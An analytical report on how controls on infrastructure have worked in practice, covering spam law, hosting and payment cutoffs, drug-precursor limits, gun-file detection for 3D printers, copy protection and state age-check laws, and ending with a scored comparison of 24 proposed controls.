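Governments and companies adopted most of the controls described so far without measuring what they would do. The best measurements come from spam and illegal drugs, where a control sometimes took effect overnight and researchers already had counts from before it. No printer mandate is in force yet, so nobody can measure its effect, but researchers have tested the kind of software it would need.

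### CAN-SPAM and the volume of spam

Kigerl (2010), in *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act*, found that the Act had no observable effect on how much spam people sent or received, or on how much came from inside the United States. He also checked spam messages against three of the Act's rules and found that compliance with two did not change and compliance with the third fell.

Kigerl later studied a much longer record of about 5.5 million spam messages that people in the United States received from early 1998 to late 2013. His month-by-month chart, published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2015), shows no obvious change in January 2004, when the Act took effect, or in May 2008, when new provisions spelled out the opt-out rules.

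He then compared monthly spam with 13 measures of enforcement taken from news articles. *Deterring Spammers* reports that prosecutions, convictions and long jail sentences may have reduced spam, while short sentences seemed to embolden spammers. If so, stricter enforcement could have made the government's output rule more effective. The result is fragile, though. With 13 unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is about an even chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Prosecutors may also bring more cases when spam is heavy, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect.

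Few spammers seem to have obeyed the Act. MX Logic, which sold spam filters, checked 10,000 random spam messages a week during 2004. Compliance ranged from 0.54% in July to 7% in December, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?*. Two years later, compliance never reached 1%, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

Those percentages probably make the Act look worse than it was. A shop that adds a working unsubscribe link and honours it may stop counting as a spammer, so its messages drop out of the sample. The Act could have improved the behaviour of thousands of ordinary companies without changing MX Logic's figure.

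The larger difficulty is that the Act took effect nationwide on the same day, so there is no unaffected group of Americans to compare. Spam was also growing for other reasons, including the spread of infected home computers. A related study, *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act*, controlled for economic and technological trends, but this helps only if it included the right ones. The evidence shows that spam did not fall dramatically, though it may have grown somewhat faster without the law.

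### Disconnecting a host

McColo, a hosting company in California, had customers who controlled six large *botnets*, networks of infected computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. Complaints about McColo had achieved nothing. On 11 November 2008 the two companies that connected it to the internet cut it off, after seeing the findings of a *Washington Post* investigation. No law required them to do so.

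Google, which filtered mail for businesses, saw spam fall by 70% immediately after the shutdown (Google, 2009). By January it had risen by 156% from that low, so a firm that had been getting 100 spam messages a day would have dropped to 30 and then returned to about 77. By the second half of March, a little over four months after the shutdown, volume was back where it had started, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009).

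It is fairly certain that McColo's disconnection caused the fall, because an accident temporarily undid the disconnection, which rarely happens in natural experiments. According to Spamhaus, which runs blocklists, the bots started sending spam again when McColo got back online for a few hours through another network, Telia.

Other reports put the fall between 5% and 90%. Spamhaus saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts, and thought the low figures came from counting spam after blocklists had removed much of it. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found something similar at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider discarded up to 900,000 messages on some days because they were sent to addresses that did not exist. Afterwards it discarded about 50,000 a day. Much of the spam that vanished would therefore never have been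 read, and users probably noticed less improvement than the headline figures suggest.

Later shutdowns achieved less. After the host 3FN went down in 2009, spam recovered in less than a month, and after Real Host went down it took two days, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Google's staff suspected that spammers had learned from McColo and built botnets that no single host could take down. Security teams then went after the botnets themselves. They crippled one, Mega-D, that had infected more than 250,000 computers. In early 2010 spam was 12% below the previous quarter but still 6% above the year before. (Google was selling mail filtering and had some interest in reporting that spammers were resilient, but its account fits what others saw.)

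The evidence on blocking port 25 for home customers is much thinner. Comcast reported in 2004 that spam from its network fell by about a third after it began blocking the port for suspicious customers. The company counted only its own outgoing mail, so it could not tell whether the spammers had moved to computers on other networks, which is the most important question. Providers adopted the block at different times, so a researcher with records from many of them could compare early and late adopters.

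Identity checks on website names have a similar problem. In 2009 China's domain regulator began requiring applicants for .cn names to submit a paper application and a copy of their identity document. Spammers moved to Russian names, and a security firm later found that a third of the distinct domains in the spam it examined ended in .ru, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. The check may well have worked for China, but it did much less for people receiving spam.

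### Cutting off the sellers' banks

Spammers who advertise products get paid only if somebody buys the goods, and most buyers pay by card. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, therefore traced spam to the banks that took the payments. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, identified the ones that led to sellers of medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and then bought goods from those sellers. Card records for 76 purchases showed which banks had taken the money on the sellers' behalf. Three banks served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam.

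They compared this with the other services a spammer needs. One company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the domains, so it also looked like a good control point, but a seller could get a new domain elsewhere in minutes, for less than a dollar in bulk. A separate study, *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011), had found that spammers easily got round pressure on such companies. A new account for taking card payments, by contrast, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks wanted such customers.

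That forecast was soon tested. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules, and brand owners began making undercover purchases and complaining to the card networks, which put pressure on the sellers' banks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales operations over two years. They completed 429 and matched them with the dates of the complaints. In nearly every case, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

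What the seller did next is more interesting.

| Next purchase after an account closed | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to another bank, and the share that stopped taking payments altogether was about the same with or without a complaint. The two trades differed, however. Among software sellers, 6 of 16 closed accounts with a complaint led to no further purchase, compared with 8 of 44 without one. Among medicine sellers, complaints made no such difference (4 of 32 compared with 26 of 141). These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

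Better evidence that the software campaign worked comes from the sellers. McCoy and colleagues read the sellers' notices and Russian-language forums, where one participant wrote that every software programme had closed. A big software maker had pursued all of them at once, and then each new account they opened. Changing banks was also expensive because the old bank could keep the money it had withheld to cover refunds, sometimes more than $1 million.

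Some of the disruption had nothing to do with complaints, because a Latvian bank that handled payments for several software sellers collapsed in the same month as the campaign. Some surviving sellers also got better at spotting undercover buyers, so a refused order might mean only that they had spotted the researchers. That caution lost them sales. When one medicine programme began asking new customers for photo identification, one of its advertisers complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

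McCoy and colleagues measured whether sellers could take payment, not how much spam people received. Spam that advertises nothing for sale, such as messages carrying viruses, would not depend on the banks that handle those payments.

### Controlling the ingredients of a drug

Controls on methamphetamine precursors are the closest parallel to a rule on hardware, because cooks need these particular chemicals, which also have lawful uses in medicine. In mid-1995 the American government shut down two suppliers that investigators believed provided more than half of the precursors used in illegal laboratories.

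*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used Californian records to measure the effects of a 1995 US government crackdown on suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55%. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within about 18. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even at the height of the shortage.

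Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to a very concentrated supply of ingredients. They warned that it "may be difficult to replicate for drugs with less centralized sources of supply", in a passage reproduced in *It's hard to change a market* on Adam Shostack's blog. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* compared the episode with Australia's heroin shortage, where researchers found similar benefits but have argued ever since about how much the police contributed to it.

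A decade later, American states began limiting sales of cold medicines that contain the same kind of ingredient. Because they did so at different times, researchers could compare states that had acted with states that had not yet done so, which is a better design than studying a single national shock. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, could supply it instead.

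Whether closing a third of home drug laboratories counts as success depends on the goal. It has some value for safety, because these laboratories can burn down houses and poison children. But it did not reduce addiction, and the rules inconvenienced people with colds. The same question will come up with 3D printers, since a mandate could reduce printed guns without reducing shootings.

### Size of the first effect and speed of recovery

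| Control | First effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Price tripled, purity fell from 90% to 20% | 4 months for price, about 18 for purity |
| State limits on cold medicine | 36% fewer laboratories | No change in drug use to recover from |
| McColo, 2008 | 60–70% less spam | About 4 months |
| Card accounts of software sellers, 2011 | Many sellers lost their banks or closed | Still disrupted in mid-2012 |

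Where a few suppliers served most offenders, cutting off those suppliers had a large, immediate effect, far larger than any researchers could detect from CAN-SPAM. In most cases the effect wore off, usually over months.

Concentration seems to explain the size of the initial effect better than how long it lasted. Six botnets depended on McColo, a very high degree of concentration, but they used it because it was convenient, and plenty of other hosts would do. Merchant banks were about as concentrated, but a seller who lost one had trouble finding another. The longer-run effect depends on how much time and money an offender needs to replace the supplier. NauNet fits this too, since it had a large share of spam domains but almost no power over spammers.

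Persistence may matter just as much. Sellers of software and medicines used many of the same banks, and ten of the 30 that McCoy and colleagues found served both trades. The software sellers did worse. They faced a complainant who kept filing complaints, whereas complaints about medicines were patchier and the medicine trade was bigger and richer. On this evidence, a government that controls a bottleneck but then neglects it should expect to lose most of the benefit.

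Four cases are a small sample, and researchers tend to study shocks big enough to see on a graph, so disconnections that made no difference may be missing. Permanent rules could also have smaller or larger effects than these shocks did. McColo's customers had no warning, while California and New York have given printer buyers years of notice, which is enough time to buy an old machine. An announced rule might therefore have a smaller initial effect than a surprise. But cutting off McColo left every other host free to take its customers, and the effect of a rule that bound all hosts might have lasted longer. None of these natural experiments can show which difference matters more.

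The studies also leave out most of the harm done by the controls themselves. Clayton counted the spam that a British provider stopped receiving, but nobody counted the lawful websites, if any, that went down with McColo. McCoy and colleagues did not measure how many honest pharmacies found it harder to open a card account after Visa's new rules. The studies are therefore much better evidence on whether a control reduces the harm it targets than on whether it is worth having.

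### Can software recognise a gun file?

The accuracy figures for detection software come from laboratory tests, where researchers choose both the guns and the harmless objects. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) reported that a program sorted images of printable objects correctly 98.16% of the time.

Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* is a harder and more useful test. It covers one kind of part, the small device that turns a Glock pistol into a machine gun. The benchmark mixes thousands of disguised but still printable versions of 28 designs with ordinary objects and mechanical parts. The paper's best detector computes a fingerprint from how an object's surface would vibrate, which depends on its shape. On files it had not seen before, it raised no false alarms among 1,000 harmless objects and missed two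 of about 4,000 devices. A program that looked only for exact copies of known files did no better than chance.

This helps the case for printer mandates and is better than many opponents predicted. But guns are so rare among the things people print that even an accurate detector could block mostly lawful jobs. Suppose one print job in 100,000 is a prohibited gun part, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of both prohibited and lawful jobs. Out of 10 million jobs, 100 are prohibited and the detector catches 99 of them. It also blocks 1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 100,000 lawful jobs. That is about 1,010 lawful jobs blocked for each gun part.

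Accuracy is a poor guide here because a printer that had no detector and printed everything would make the right decision 99,999 times in 100,000.

| Detector | Prohibited jobs caught, of 100 | Lawful jobs blocked, of about 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | 99 | 100,000 |
| The 2018 program, if it errs equally both ways | 98 | 184,000 |
| False alarms on 0.3% of lawful jobs | nearly 100 | 30,000 |
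| Columbia's goal for real use | nearly 100 | 1,000 |

The table includes a 0.3% row because a perfect score on 1,000 files doesn't rule out that error rate. A detector that wrongly blocked three files in 1,000 would still pass such a test about one time in 20. The Columbia team wants fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 and fewer than one miss in 1,000 before anyone deploys the software. They say that guaranteeing this would take 10 to 100 times more data, and they are confident they can get there. To be reasonably sure of the false-alarm rate alone, they would need to test about 30,000 harmless files without a single error.

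Even their goal would mean about ten blocked lawful jobs for every gun part. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a block. If owners can send blocked files to a person who clears each one in five minutes, 1,000 files would take one person about two working weeks, and 100,000 would take five people about a year. Blocking jobs with no appeal would be much worse, and reporting each block to the police would be worse still.

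The rate of one job in 100,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one job in 1,000 were a gun part, the 99% detector would block about ten lawful jobs for each prohibited one instead of 1,010. The Columbia page reports that New York City police seized about 100 printed guns in 2019 and more than 600 in 2022, but nobody knows how many lawful objects New Yorkers printed over the same period.

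False alarms would also fall unevenly on printer owners. If the software mistakes a popular bracket for a gun part, everyone who prints that bracket gets blocked, and a small business that sells it has to stop until somebody fixes the catalogue. A repeated mistake like this is easier to find and correct than thousands of unrelated ones. The harmless files in Columbia's test were everyday objects and machine parts. Film props, toy guns and lawful accessories would be harder to tell apart from gun parts, so their makers have the most reason to worry.

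Adding more kinds of gun part to the catalogue would raise the number of false alarms. If a complete system needed 50 checks like Columbia's, each wrongly blocking one lawful job in 10,000, and the mistakes fell on different objects, the system would wrongly block about one lawful job in 200, or 50,000 in 10 million. A well-designed system would do better by sharing information between the checks, but the error rate for one device still can't be used as the rate for all guns.

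The test helps answer the objection that every design would have to go to the manufacturer's servers. Columbia's detectors ran on an ordinary laptop and took about a tenth of a second or less per file, which suggests that the software that prepares a design for printing could check it on the owner's computer. The test does not show that a cheap printer could run the check by itself, and a check on a machine the owner controls is easier to remove.

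The biggest gap in the Columbia team's detectors is new designs. The detectors recognise known designs and disguised versions of them, but the team expects a truly new design to get through. Closing that gap would mean judging whether an object could work as a gun part instead of whether it looks like one, which is a much harder problem. Until somebody solves it, the catalogue will need constant updates, and the miss rate in people's homes will depend on whether the updates reach printers faster than new designs do.

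## What predicts escalation across the cases

Some general-purpose machines already block certain uses, as 3D printers would under New York's proposal. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Schneier (2026) compares the proposal with digital rights management, software that limits what people can copy, because both try to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things. Film studios and record companies have asked for such limits since the 1970s, with mixed results. Central banks got copiers to block banknote copying with almost no opposition, and American states are now moving age checks from websites to phones. Together with the cases on encryption, guns, spam and AI, these make 24 proposed controls, enough for a rough comparison of which ones governments and companies adopted and which lasted.

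### Copyright and the machines that copy

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They could not practically sue every household that taped a programme, so they asked the courts to hold the manufacturer responsible. An appeals court sided with them in 1981, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4 in 1984. It held that taping a broadcast to watch later was lawful, and that a company could sell a copying machine "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Congress considered a royalty on recorders and blank tapes during the same years but never passed one.

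The 1984 Betamax ruling kept courts from holding companies liable for selling video recorders, but left Congress free to regulate the machines. In 1998 Congress required new VHS recorders to respond to Macrovision, a signal on many pre-recorded tapes that spoils copies. The same law barred studios from using the signal on ordinary broadcasts, so viewers could still record them to watch later.

In a similar fight over digital tape, record companies backed a 1987 bill to put a chip called Copycode in every recorder. The companies would remove a narrow band of frequencies from their music, and the chip would block the recording of anything with that gap. The government's standards laboratory tested the system and reported in 1988 that the gap audibly changed some music, that the chip made mistakes and that people could easily get round it. The bill did not pass. The case is an unusually clean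 test of Rizzo and Whitman's point that people back a second policy only if they think it would work.

Five years later Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which required a different chip. It let a recorder copy an original disc but marked the copy, and recorders that read the mark would not copy it again. Someone with one disc could make 20 copies for friends, but none of the friends could make digital copies of theirs. Manufacturers paid a royalty of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media, which went to musicians, publishers and record companies. In return, nobody could sue consumers for copying music at home for their own use. Songwriters and publishers had sued Sony in 1990 and settled on the understanding that both sides would support such a law, so by 1992 hardly anyone was left to oppose it.

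The Act did not cover ordinary computers, and an appeals court held in 1999 that it did not cover a portable MP3 player either. Copying moved to computers, as displacement would predict, and the studios asked for controls on those too. In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill to require copy protection in practically every device that could play or copy digital works. Industry would have had a year to agree on a standard, and if it failed, the FCC would have written one. Disney supported the bill, the computer industry fought it, and it never got a committee vote. The 1992 Act had required an existing chip in a product that few people owned, while the Hollings bill would have required a technology that nobody had yet designed in machines that most offices and many homes depended on.

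In November 2003 the FCC tried something narrower, ordering manufacturers to make digital televisions enforce a "broadcast flag", a marker that would stop viewers from sending programmes over the internet. Digital broadcasts were still too large for most people to share, so the FCC was acting on a forecast. Libraries and consumer groups sued, and in May 2005, two months before the rule was due to start, a federal appeals court struck it down. The court held that Congress had given the FCC power over transmissions, not over what a television does with a programme it has already received. Studios asked Congress to give the FCC that power, but Congress did not.

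### Why copiers refuse banknotes

In the 1990s, colour copiers and scanners made it easy for amateurs to forge money. American officials said that digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeits they found in 1995 and nearly 40% in 2002. A group of central banks commissioned software that recognises banknotes and offered it to makers of equipment and image-editing software, who adopted it voluntarily. In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed that colour copiers were reacting to a pattern of small rings printed on many notes. In early 2004 users discovered that a new version of Adobe Photoshop would not open scans of money. Adobe confirmed that it had added the software at the central banks' request, and kept the block despite some complaints.

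Banknote designers can add a mark for machines to find, which makes detection much easier than Columbia's task of detecting gun parts. People who design printable guns have good reason to avoid such a mark. Few people have a lawful need to copy money, so mistakes also inconvenience almost nobody.

The banknote case is awkward for a theory that starts from failure. Forgery by amateurs was growing, but police were enforcing the law against it, and official estimates put counterfeits at about one American note in 10,000 or fewer. Central banks acted because they could see a cheap way to head the problem off. The case also counts against the expectation that people will find new uses for any control point, because about 30 years on, copiers' known refusals still concern almost only money. (Tracing is another matter. Many colour laser printers add faint yellow dots that encode the machine's serial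 number, and EFF worked out one maker's code in 2005. The dots can identify the printer behind any document, not just a forged note.)

### Age checks move from websites to phones

After courts struck down the federal attempt to keep indecent material from minors online, American states tried again in the 2020s with laws requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in June 2025. These laws work only on sites that obey them. In Louisiana, searches for sites that checked ages fell after the law took effect, while searches for sites that did not check rose, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Bill Study* (2026) of a proposed app-store law. Utah passed an age-check law in 2023, and Pornhub's owner, Aylo, responded by blocking its free sites there, according to News From The States.

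Texas, Utah and Louisiana then went from setting standards for internet platforms to putting responsibility on app stores and app developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Use App Store Controls to Keep Online Content From Minors* (2026). Their laws require app stores to establish the age of every account holder, link each minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before each download or purchase.

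California instead applied its age rule to the operating system. From 2027, phones and computers must prompt users for their birth date or age at setup, then tell apps which of four age brackets the user is in (CalMatters, *AB 1043*, 2025). Users don't have to show an identity document. The legislature had already amended the law by September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1856*, 2026).

The dates below come from the Virginia study and the law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), except the last, which comes from September news reports.

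| State and year of passage | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2025 | App stores and developers | Starts May 2027, and only private citizens can sue |
| Texas, 2025 | App stores and developers | In force since 28 May 2026 |
| Louisiana, 2025 | App stores and developers | Starts July 2027, a year late |
| California, 2025 | Operating systems | Starts January 2027 |
| Alabama, 2026 | App stores and developers | Starts January 2027 |
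| Colorado, 2026 | Operating systems and app stores | Starts July 2028 |
| Utah, 2026 | Adult sites, for visitors who hide their location | Took effect September 2026, but the state agreed not to enforce it against Aylo for now |

A federal judge blocked Texas's app store age verification law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect, because he thought it probably violated the First Amendment (JURIST, *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court for Texas, suspended his order during the appeal. In a one-sentence order in July, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene (*Order List*, 2026). The technology trade group CCIA (2026), which is suing Texas, stressed that this left the final ruling to the lower courts, and the dispute was still open in August.

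Supporters think the problem is easier to solve on the phone. The America First Policy Institute's *App Store Accountability Act Model Policy* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank, would have Congress formally find that more parental controls in operating systems and app stores could solve many child-safety problems. Apple and Google run most app stores, so a single check could replace thousands. Some of the platforms targeted by earlier rules were also pleased, since the duty would fall mainly on Apple and Google.

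The Virginia study found the app-store approach both too broad and too narrow. Everyone has to prove their age, even to download a weather app, yet a child can still open Instagram in the phone's browser. Submitting identity documents also creates a risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that someone had obtained images of identity documents for about 70,000 accounts from a company that checked ages for it. The App Association (2026), a trade body for small developers, raised the same worry when a House committee approved a federal app-store bill in March. It preferred a rival bill that covers only apps that treat children and adults differently.

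Proposals keep reaching further. A bill introduced in Congress in April would require operating systems to verify every user's age, according to The Lobby News' *Parents Decide Act* (2026), though it has not left committee. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes a large package on children's safety that the House passed on 29 June. Meanwhile, the White House was working on a Senate package that would include the app-store bill, according to Politico reporting cited in Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*.

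### The argument over VPNs

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the user appears to be at the server's location. EFF describes a predictable cycle in which a government requires age checks, VPN use surges and lawmakers decide that VPNs are the problem. The clearest example is Utah, whose 2026 law treats anyone physically in the state as accessing a site from Utah even if they use a VPN. It also forbids adult sites to explain how to avoid the checks with a VPN.

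Sites cannot reliably tell whether a visitor with a German address is actually in Salt Lake City, as TechRadar's *Utah won't force VPN rules on major adult-only sites* explains. EFF fears that sites would respond by checking the age of every visitor worldwide. Aylo sued, and Utah agreed not to enforce the rule against it until the judge decides. Governments often agree to wait while a court considers a case, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the law cannot work. Gizmodo's *The VPN Industry Said Utah's Law Was Unworkable* overstates it by treating it as an admission. Wisconsin dropped a similar provision after opponents campaigned against it.

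In January 2026 Britain's House of Lords voted by 207 to 159 to ban VPNs for under-18s, against the government's wishes, according to TechRadar's *UK government targets VPNs in new online safety consultation*. Six months later the government announced that it would neither ban VPNs nor put an age limit on them.

Ministers had looked at how children get round age checks. A survey quoted in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) found that 32% of children admitted doing so. The usual methods were entering a false birth date (13% of those aged 9 to 16) and borrowing someone else's account (9%). Only 7% to 10% of the children who used VPNs did so to avoid age checks, according to TechRadar's *'This is the right call'* (2026). The government asked Ofcom to study what platforms could do, and kept the option of acting later.

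Australia's experience supports that decision. It banned under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025, and three months later more than 85% of the under-16s in one survey were still using them. In another survey, only 4% to 5% of the children who still used the platforms had tried a VPN or something similar. Most hadn't needed a workaround because the platforms had never identified their accounts as children's. The natural remedy is to make the platforms check ages properly. A government that looked only at the 85% figure might have targeted VPNs instead, with little effect.

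### Scoring the cases

The first eight columns of the table record conditions at the time somebody proposed the control.

- Failing: backers could point to an existing rule that many people were breaking.
- Hidden: officials could rarely identify the people breaking it.
- Few: a handful of firms could apply the control to most users.
- Grave: the harm was death, sexual abuse or something else that nobody can undo.
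- Event: a shocking incident had made national news in the previous two years.
- Bar: courts had blocked rules on the conduct itself.
- Fix: a sponsor said that working technology existed.
- Quiet: no organised group of users or firms campaigned against the control.

Y means yes, a dash means no, and a question mark means the evidence is mixed. "Enacted" covers statutes, regulations, official orders and formal standards. "Private" means companies adopted the control without any of these. "Enforced" means the control has constrained someone in practice, even if nobody has been fined.

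| Control | Failing | Hidden | Few | Grave | Event | Bar | Fix | Quiet | Proposed | Enacted | Enforced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for VCR makers, 1976 | ? | Y | Y | – | – | – | – | – | Y | – | – | – |
| Copycode chip, 1987 | ? | Y | Y | – | – | – | Y | – | Y | – | – | – |
| Digital audio recorders, 1992 | ? | Y | Y | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | – |
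| Copy control in VCRs, 1998 | Y | Y | Y | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | – |
| Hollings bill, 2002 | Y | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Y | – | – | – |
| Broadcast flag, 2003 | – | – | Y | – | – | – | Y | – | Y | Y | – | Y |
| Banknote detection, 1990s | – | Y | Y | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | Private | Y | – |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | – | – | Y | Y | – | – | Y | – | Y | Y | – | Y |
| Key recovery for exports, 1996 | – | – | Y | Y | – | – | Y | – | Y | Y | Y | Y |
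| Key recovery at home, 1997 | – | – | – | Y | – | – | Y | – | Y | – | – | – |
| EU message scanning, 2022 | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | – | Y | – | Y | – | – | – |
| British orders to Apple, 2025 | – | – | Y | Y | – | – | Y | – | Y | Y | Y | Partly |
| Federal email sender checks, 2004 | Y | Y | Y | – | – | – | – | Y | Y | – | – | – |
| Caller-ID signatures, 2019 | Y | Y | – | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | – |
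| Google and Yahoo sender rules, 2023 | Y | Y | Y | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | Private | Y | – |
| New York printers, 2026 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | – | Y | Y | Not yet | – |
| Washington printers, 2026 | ? | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | – | Y | – | – | – |
| California printers, 2026 | ? | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | – | Y | Y | Not yet | – |
| OpenAI identity checks, 2025 | Y | Y | Y | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | Private | Y | – |
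| EU nudification safeguards, 2026 | ? | – | – | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | – |
| Texas app stores, 2025 | Y | – | Y | ? | – | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | Y | Paused |
| California operating systems, 2025 | Y | – | Y | ? | – | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Not yet | – |
| Utah VPN rule, 2026 | Y | Y | – | ? | – | – | – | – | Y | Y | On hold | – |
| British VPN limits, 2026 | Y | Y | – | ? | – | – | – | – | Y | – | – | – |

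The table leaves out AI labelling duties because no earlier rule addressed the same harm. It also leaves out one-off actions against particular suppliers, such as the disconnection of McColo.

Some of these scores could easily go the other way. Home taping gets a question mark under "Failing" because its legal status was uncertain. The Supreme Court later held that the most common kind of video taping was lawful, so people taping at home may not have been breaking any rule. California's printer law gets one because police were recovering fewer ghost guns overall but apparently more printed ones. The EU's nudification rule gets one because critics said regulators had barely tried the existing law.

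The Clipper chip counts as enacted because it became a federal standard, though it bound hardly anyone. The British orders to Apple count as partly reversed because the government dropped the first notice and then issued a narrower one. Texas's law counts as enforced because app stores have had to comply with it since May.

The "Event" score for printers rests on the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, in Manhattan in December 2024. Police said the pistol they seized from the suspect was partly 3D-printed. It is hard to show that the killing changed any legislator's vote.

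The printers' "Fix" scores are generous. Sponsors said the technology existed, but as Stevenson pointed out, California's legislature put off the question until a standards body acted.

### Does failure predict proposals, and do other things predict enactment?

It is plausible that people propose a control when an output rule fails, while other conditions determine whether anyone adopts it. Governments or companies adopted 16 of the 24 controls.

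| Condition | Of 16 adopted | Of 8 not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | 8 | 4 |
| Hidden | 9 | 6 |
| Few | 13 | 5 |
| Grave | 6 | 3 |
| Event | 3 | 1 |
| Bar | 2 | 0 |
| Fix | 15 | 4 |
| Quiet | 8 | 1 |

The hypothesis does fairly well on enactment. Half of the adopted controls followed a failing rule, as did half of those not adopted. If question marks count as yes, the share is higher among the controls that were not adopted (seven of eight, against 11 of 16). A failing rule therefore doesn't seem to help a control get adopted. A claimed fix and weak opposition do help, and a small number of suppliers also helps, though less clearly. Grave harm makes no difference in this set, which is surprising given how often sponsors talk about it.

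The gap for a claimed fix is the largest, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time. But if the eight conditions were unrelated, the chance that at least one would show such a gap by luck would be roughly one in five. Recoding the three printer laws as "no fix" would barely change the gap, at 13 of 16 against 3 of 8.

Opposition seems to matter even more after enactment. Eight of the 16 adopted controls faced organised opposition. A court or the government ended three (the broadcast flag, Clipper and key recovery for exports). Britain partly withdrew its order to Apple, a court paused Texas's law for five months, and Utah's VPN rule is on hold. The printer rules in New York and California have not started yet. Of the eight controls that faced no organised opposition, seven have stayed in force without interruption and the eighth is due to start in January.

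Sponsors can therefore get a control past its opponents, but often by weakening or delaying it. Utah removed its attorney general's power to enforce the app-store law, and the industry's lawsuit then ended because no state official was left to sue. In 1992, by contrast, the record companies won over opponents before the vote by agreeing to a ban on suing people who copied music at home.

All three controls that ended came from an agency or the White House, without a new vote in Congress. None of the nine statutes in the table has been repealed or finally struck down, but six of them passed in 2025 or 2026, so they may have survived more because they are new than because statutes last.

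This table can't be used to test whether failed rules make proposals for new controls more likely, because it includes only controls that were proposed. A test would also need the failing rules that led to no proposal, and nobody has a list of those. The table does show that a proposal can come without a failure, since six of the 24 controls had no failing rule behind them. Utah's sequence from website checks to its VPN rule fits the hypothesis well. In Britain, too, the Lords voted on VPNs about six months after age checks set off a surge in VPN sign-ups.

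### Cases that do not fit

Banknote detection contradicts the idea that failure comes first, and so does encryption in the 1990s, when officials were acting on a forecast.

The EU's scanning proposal involved a failing rule, hidden offenders, a few large suppliers, serious harm and sponsors who said the technology was ready. By most of the conditions above, it should have passed. Strong opposition alone doesn't explain why it didn't, because the printer laws also had strong opponents and passed.

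Washington's printer bill is the hardest case to explain with the eight conditions, because it scored the same as California's but died, while California's became law. The difference may be that Washington's legislature had a milder bill to pass instead, or it may just be the committee's calendar. The conditions also cannot explain why Utah passed a rule on VPNs despite organised opposition and no working technology to support it, while Britain, which had more evidence, rejected a similar idea.

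Congress never required sender checks for email, although nobody campaigned against them, probably because the largest mail providers were already building their own.

### How far to trust the pattern

Twenty-four controls is a small sample for eight conditions, and the controls are not independent. Alabama's app-store law largely copies Louisiana's, and later state bills took over Utah's definition of a "significant change" to an app. New York, Washington, Colorado and California all considered similar printer bills, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. Counting each state separately therefore overstates the evidence. Nineteen of the 24 controls are American, and American courts and lobbying are unusual in ways that matter here, including strong protection for speech. Several cases are also unfinished, and one ruling on the Texas law could change the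 scores for others.

Hindsight can bias the scoring in a subtler way. Anyone scoring Hollings's bill today knows that it failed, and may therefore conclude that its sponsors had no ready fix. Knowing the outcome may also lead people to remember the opposition to a control that collapsed and overlook complaints about one that survived.

The worst problem is selection bias. Suppose a country has 1,000 rules that many people break and 200 that most people obey, and that 2% of each kind lead to an infrastructure control. Failure then has no effect on the chance of escalation, but 20 controls follow broken rules and four follow obeyed ones. A historian who studied only those 24 controls would find that five out of six followed a failure, and might conclude that failure causes escalation.

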